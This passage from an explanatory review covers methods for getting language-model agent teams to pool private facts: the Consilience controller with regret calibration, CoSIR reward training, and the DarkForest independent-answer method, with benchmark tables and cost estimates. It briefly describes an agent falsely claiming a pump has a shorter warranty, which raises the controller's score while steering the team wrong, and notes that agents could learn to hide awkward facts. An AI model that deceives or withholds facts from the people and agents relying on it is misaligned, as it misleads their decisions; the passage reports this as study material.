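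In the next step, *calibration*, the program tries each of the four interventions separately from the same point in the discussion. In each trial, an agent writes a message and all the agents report their updated beliefs. The *regret* of an intervention is how much worse its score is than the best score among the trials. If the proposed intervention improves the score by 0.10 and the best one improves it by 0.15, the regret is 0.05.

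Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions, run in the same way, to set a threshold for acceptable regret. With 20 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, for example, the threshold would be the 19th smallest of the 20 regrets recorded at that round. If the regret of the controller's proposal exceeds the threshold, the program uses the intervention with the best score instead.

The choice of speaker depends on the intervention. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the team's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, since it is presumably the most likely to have unshared information. The speaker's message is added to the transcript, and all the agents report their beliefs again. This repeats until the team votes.

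#### What the guarantee covers

Babu and colleagues prove that the regret of the controller's proposal at a given round will stay within the threshold with at least the target probability. The proof assumes that the new discussion resembles the calibration discussions at that round. Replacing an intervention early can make later rounds less like those in the calibration discussions, so the assumption is less likely to hold as the discussion proceeds.

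The guarantee applies to each round separately. With a 90% target and ten independent rounds, all ten proposals would stay within their thresholds only 35% of the time. The program replaces any proposal that exceeds its threshold, so the interventions used always stay within the threshold, but the threshold may be large.

A low regret also doesn't mean that the team is closer to the right answer. In the pump example, Y falsely says that B has the shorter warranty. Y's teammates become more certain of A and agree more, and the claim looks like new evidence. All of this improves the score while moving the team toward the wrong pump. Babu and colleagues state that they don't guarantee a correct answer.

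#### How much the controller helps

The table shows the average accuracy of the same 12 language models on HiddenBench. In the fixed-order discussions, agents took turns without a controller and averaged 27%. Agents that received all the facts but didn't talk averaged 70%.

| Controller | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 82% | 83% |
| Small neural network | 76% | 77% |
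| Language model | 80% | 80% |
| Language model that can end the discussion | 80% | 80% |

Calibration made almost no difference to accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the percentages with calibration are consistent with a total of 45 tasks, and those without it with all 65. It isn't clear why the program should ever accept a proposal with positive regret. By the time it has computed the regret, it has already tried all four interventions and could use the best one.

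Controllers seem to help more by asking for evidence than by provoking argument. When Babu and colleagues removed requests addressed to quiet agents, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points across the four controllers. Removing requests for new facts lowered it by 3.8 points and removing challenges by 1.2, while removing requests to explain disagreement made no difference. The largest losses, of 12 to 14 points, occurred with the controller that could end the discussion, perhaps because it called the vote before the missing facts came out.

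Choosing the speaker carefully mattered less. It improved the discussion score slightly more than taking turns did, but taking turns led to slightly lower regret. Choosing whoever had already spoken most made the score worse. A team could therefore probably get much of the benefit by asking each member in turn for a fact that nobody has mentioned.

Part of the gap between 27% and the controllers' 76% to 83% may come from the prompts. In Babu and colleagues' study, each agent sees which facts only it has and is told to share useful evidence. Similar hints raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. If the fixed-order agents lacked these hints, some of the improvement credited to the controllers is due to the hints.

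The advantage was also smaller on a set of travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated themselves. Agents averaged 49.8% after fixed-order discussion and 66.8% with the best controller. The neural network scored 50.7%, barely better than the fixed order. Agents with all the facts scored only 36.6% without discussion, so these tasks tested how well agents weighed travellers' preferences at least as much as whether they disclosed them.

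### Training agents to share, ask and listen

Agents that disclose facts by habit wouldn't need a controller to ask for them. Chen and colleagues trained three small models to form this habit, using a method they call CoSIR. The models practised on the rating-table task, where a program can calculate how much each message reduces team surprisal.

The same model plays every member of the team. At each turn it writes 16 alternative messages, and the program scores them all, then picks one at random to continue the discussion. Training then makes the parts of messages that scored well more likely. Chen and colleagues reward each step of pooling separately.

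An agent earns credit for *sharing* in proportion to how much it reduces its listeners' surprisal. The program assumes that each listener has a 70% chance of receiving an ordinary message, so a true rating that would reduce surprisal by 2 bits earns 1.4, minus 0.01 for reading time. The rating must also follow from what the speaker has read or heard, so a lucky guess earns nothing. Invented ratings incur a further penalty. An agent loses only the 0.01 for a true rating that temporarily makes the best option look worse, because agents would learn to hide awkward facts if the penalty were larger.

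The program rewards *requesting* based on how much a truthful answer would help the team. It reduces the reward if the colleague may not get another turn, and gives no reward for requesting a rating the agent already has. Because models seldom asked useful questions at first, Chen and colleagues added examples of good requests to the training.

To earn the reward for *using* facts, each agent privately chooses an option and adds up the ratings it knows. The reward is the probability that its choice is best, given those ratings, plus the share of the totals it calculated correctly. An agent can earn a high reward for a choice that turns out to be wrong, as long as the ratings it knew supported that choice.

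Each model took about 15 hours to train, over three rounds of 60 games each. Chen and colleagues then tested the models on tasks not used in training. They also trained a comparison version rewarded only for the team's final result.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts stated, before training | 68.5% | 24.5% | 9.9% |
| Private facts stated, after training | 74.3% | 33.9% | 15.3% |
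| HiddenBench accuracy, before training | 64.2% | 64.6% | 33.8% |
| Same, rewards for the final result only | 67.3% | 66.5% | 41.2% |
| Same, rewards for sharing, requesting and using | 75.0% | 71.9% | 40.0% |

Rewarding each step worked better than rewarding the final result for both Qwen models, but not for Gemma on this benchmark. The final result is a poor guide to which message deserves credit, because a team may succeed even if one agent stays silent, or fail even if that agent discloses everything.

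After training, Qwen3-8B also stated more of its private facts in its first message (69.0%, up from 61.1%). In the relief-warehouse task before training, two of the four agents never stated their private facts, and all four chose a warehouse that had lost half its roof. After training, both agents stated theirs in the first round, and all four eventually chose the right site.

The higher disclosure rate could account for much of Qwen3-8B's gain in accuracy. If its agents state private facts independently of one another, the chance that a member of a four-agent team hears all three facts it lacks rises 9 points, from 32% to 41%, which is close to the 11-point gain in accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 2 points, but accuracy rose 7, so either the agents used facts better or the count missed many disclosures.

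There is some evidence that agents did use facts better. Across three benchmarks and all three models, a language-model judge found that agents ignored a colleague's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. The judge found essentially no change in how often agents withheld information, though that measure can miss a partial improvement.

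The habits carried over unevenly to other tasks. Accuracy on Silo-Bench rose by 5 to 7 points. On SplitQA, where agents must connect facts from two documents, it rose by 8.2 points for Gemma but only 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Training isn't always better than prompting. On Silo-Bench, Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% after training, but 71.7% without training when prompted to describe its teammates' beliefs to itself before speaking.

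### When agents should exchange less

*DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often do better by saying less to one another, because a persuasive mistake can spread through a team. Agents' agreement is also weaker evidence once they have read one another's reasoning, since they may be repeating the same error.

In one system, three agents answer a question without seeing one another's work. A program groups identical answers and weighs the support for each. It gives more weight to agents, and combinations of agents, that were reliable on earlier questions, and less to agents that tend to make the same mistakes. A coordinating model then gives the final answer based on a short summary instead of the agents' full reasoning, but the program can overrule it if the weighted support strongly favours a different answer.

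The table compares this system with a debate, in which agents read and revise one another's answers, and with *self-consistency*, which takes the most common of several independent answers.

| Task | Debate | Self-consistency | DarkForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 57.4% | 71.8% | 76.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.9% | 53.0% | 58.4% |
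| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.9% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Finance (FinQA, correct results) | 3.7% | 6.3% | 15.7% |
| Law (LegalBench) | 57.6% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

DarkForest's advantage partly reflects its calibration on questions with known answers. Self-consistency is a simpler test of the argument because it involves no exchange and no such calibration, and it beat debate on five of the six tasks. However, one method with more exchange reached 86.0% on the programming task and another reached 69.0% on the legal task, both slightly above DarkForest.

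But every agent in these experiments received the same question and none held a private fact, so their messages could contain only answers and reasoning. The results are evidence that agents shouldn't copy one another's opinions, but they are weak evidence on whether agents should exchange facts.

DarkForest's method would fail on a hidden profile because the agents work independently, which keeps them from spreading mistakes to one another but also from sharing information. X, Y and Z would each study the pumps alone and choose A. The program would find three independent answers in favour of A, and the agents' records of past reliability would not show that B uses less electricity.

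Agents can share facts and opinions at different times. The order matters because people who state a preference early judge later facts by it, and agents often adopt the majority's answer. Li and colleagues' protocol brings facts into the discussion before agents vote, and Consilience collects each agent's beliefs without showing them to the other agents. Both still refer to the leading option, so neither hides opinions completely.

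The groups studied by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are a partial exception, since knowing that another member prefers a different candidate can make people explain their own choice. An early round of opinions may therefore help when members disagree. But when they all prefer the same option, as in most hidden profiles, sharing opinions early gives them a reason to stop talking.

### The cost of getting facts out

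A discussion can end before members have shared all their private facts. Babu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B teams in which the program picked interventions at random from those within the threshold. Teams under the language-model controller exchanged 9.5 messages on average and chose correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 3.2 messages and 64.5% under the fixed rules, which ended the discussion sooner. When a four-agent team exchanges only three messages, at least one member has said nothing.

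More discussion helps only while it brings out new facts. GPT-4.1 did no better after 20 rounds of ordinary discussion than after 10. Longer human meetings have a similar problem if members spend the extra time repeating what everyone knows.

Extra messages and calls to a model also take time and money. DarkForest used about 4,700 *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write, on each mathematics problem. A method that passed agents' answers around a network used 13,800. A team with divided information can't save tokens by staying silent in this way, but it can choose a form of discussion that uses fewer of them.

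The next table estimates the number of calls needed for four agents, counting each message, belief report and assessment of a message as one call. It assumes ten messages for Consilience and leaves out initial reports and final votes.

| Method | Messages | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, then decide | 12 | 12 |
| Five ordinary rounds, with or without CoSIR training | 20 | 20 |
| Same, describing teammates' beliefs before each message | 20 | 40 |
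| Same, drafting, reviewing and revising each message | 20 | 60 |
| Consilience with fixed rules, without calibration | 10 | 60 |
| Same, with calibration | 10 | 240 |

CoSIR adds no computation to a discussion once training is over, so it suits teams that will make many decisions. The exchange-then-decide protocol needs no training and uses fewer messages than five ordinary rounds. Calibration hardly changes Consilience's accuracy but quadruples its computation, because the program writes and assesses four messages for each one it uses.
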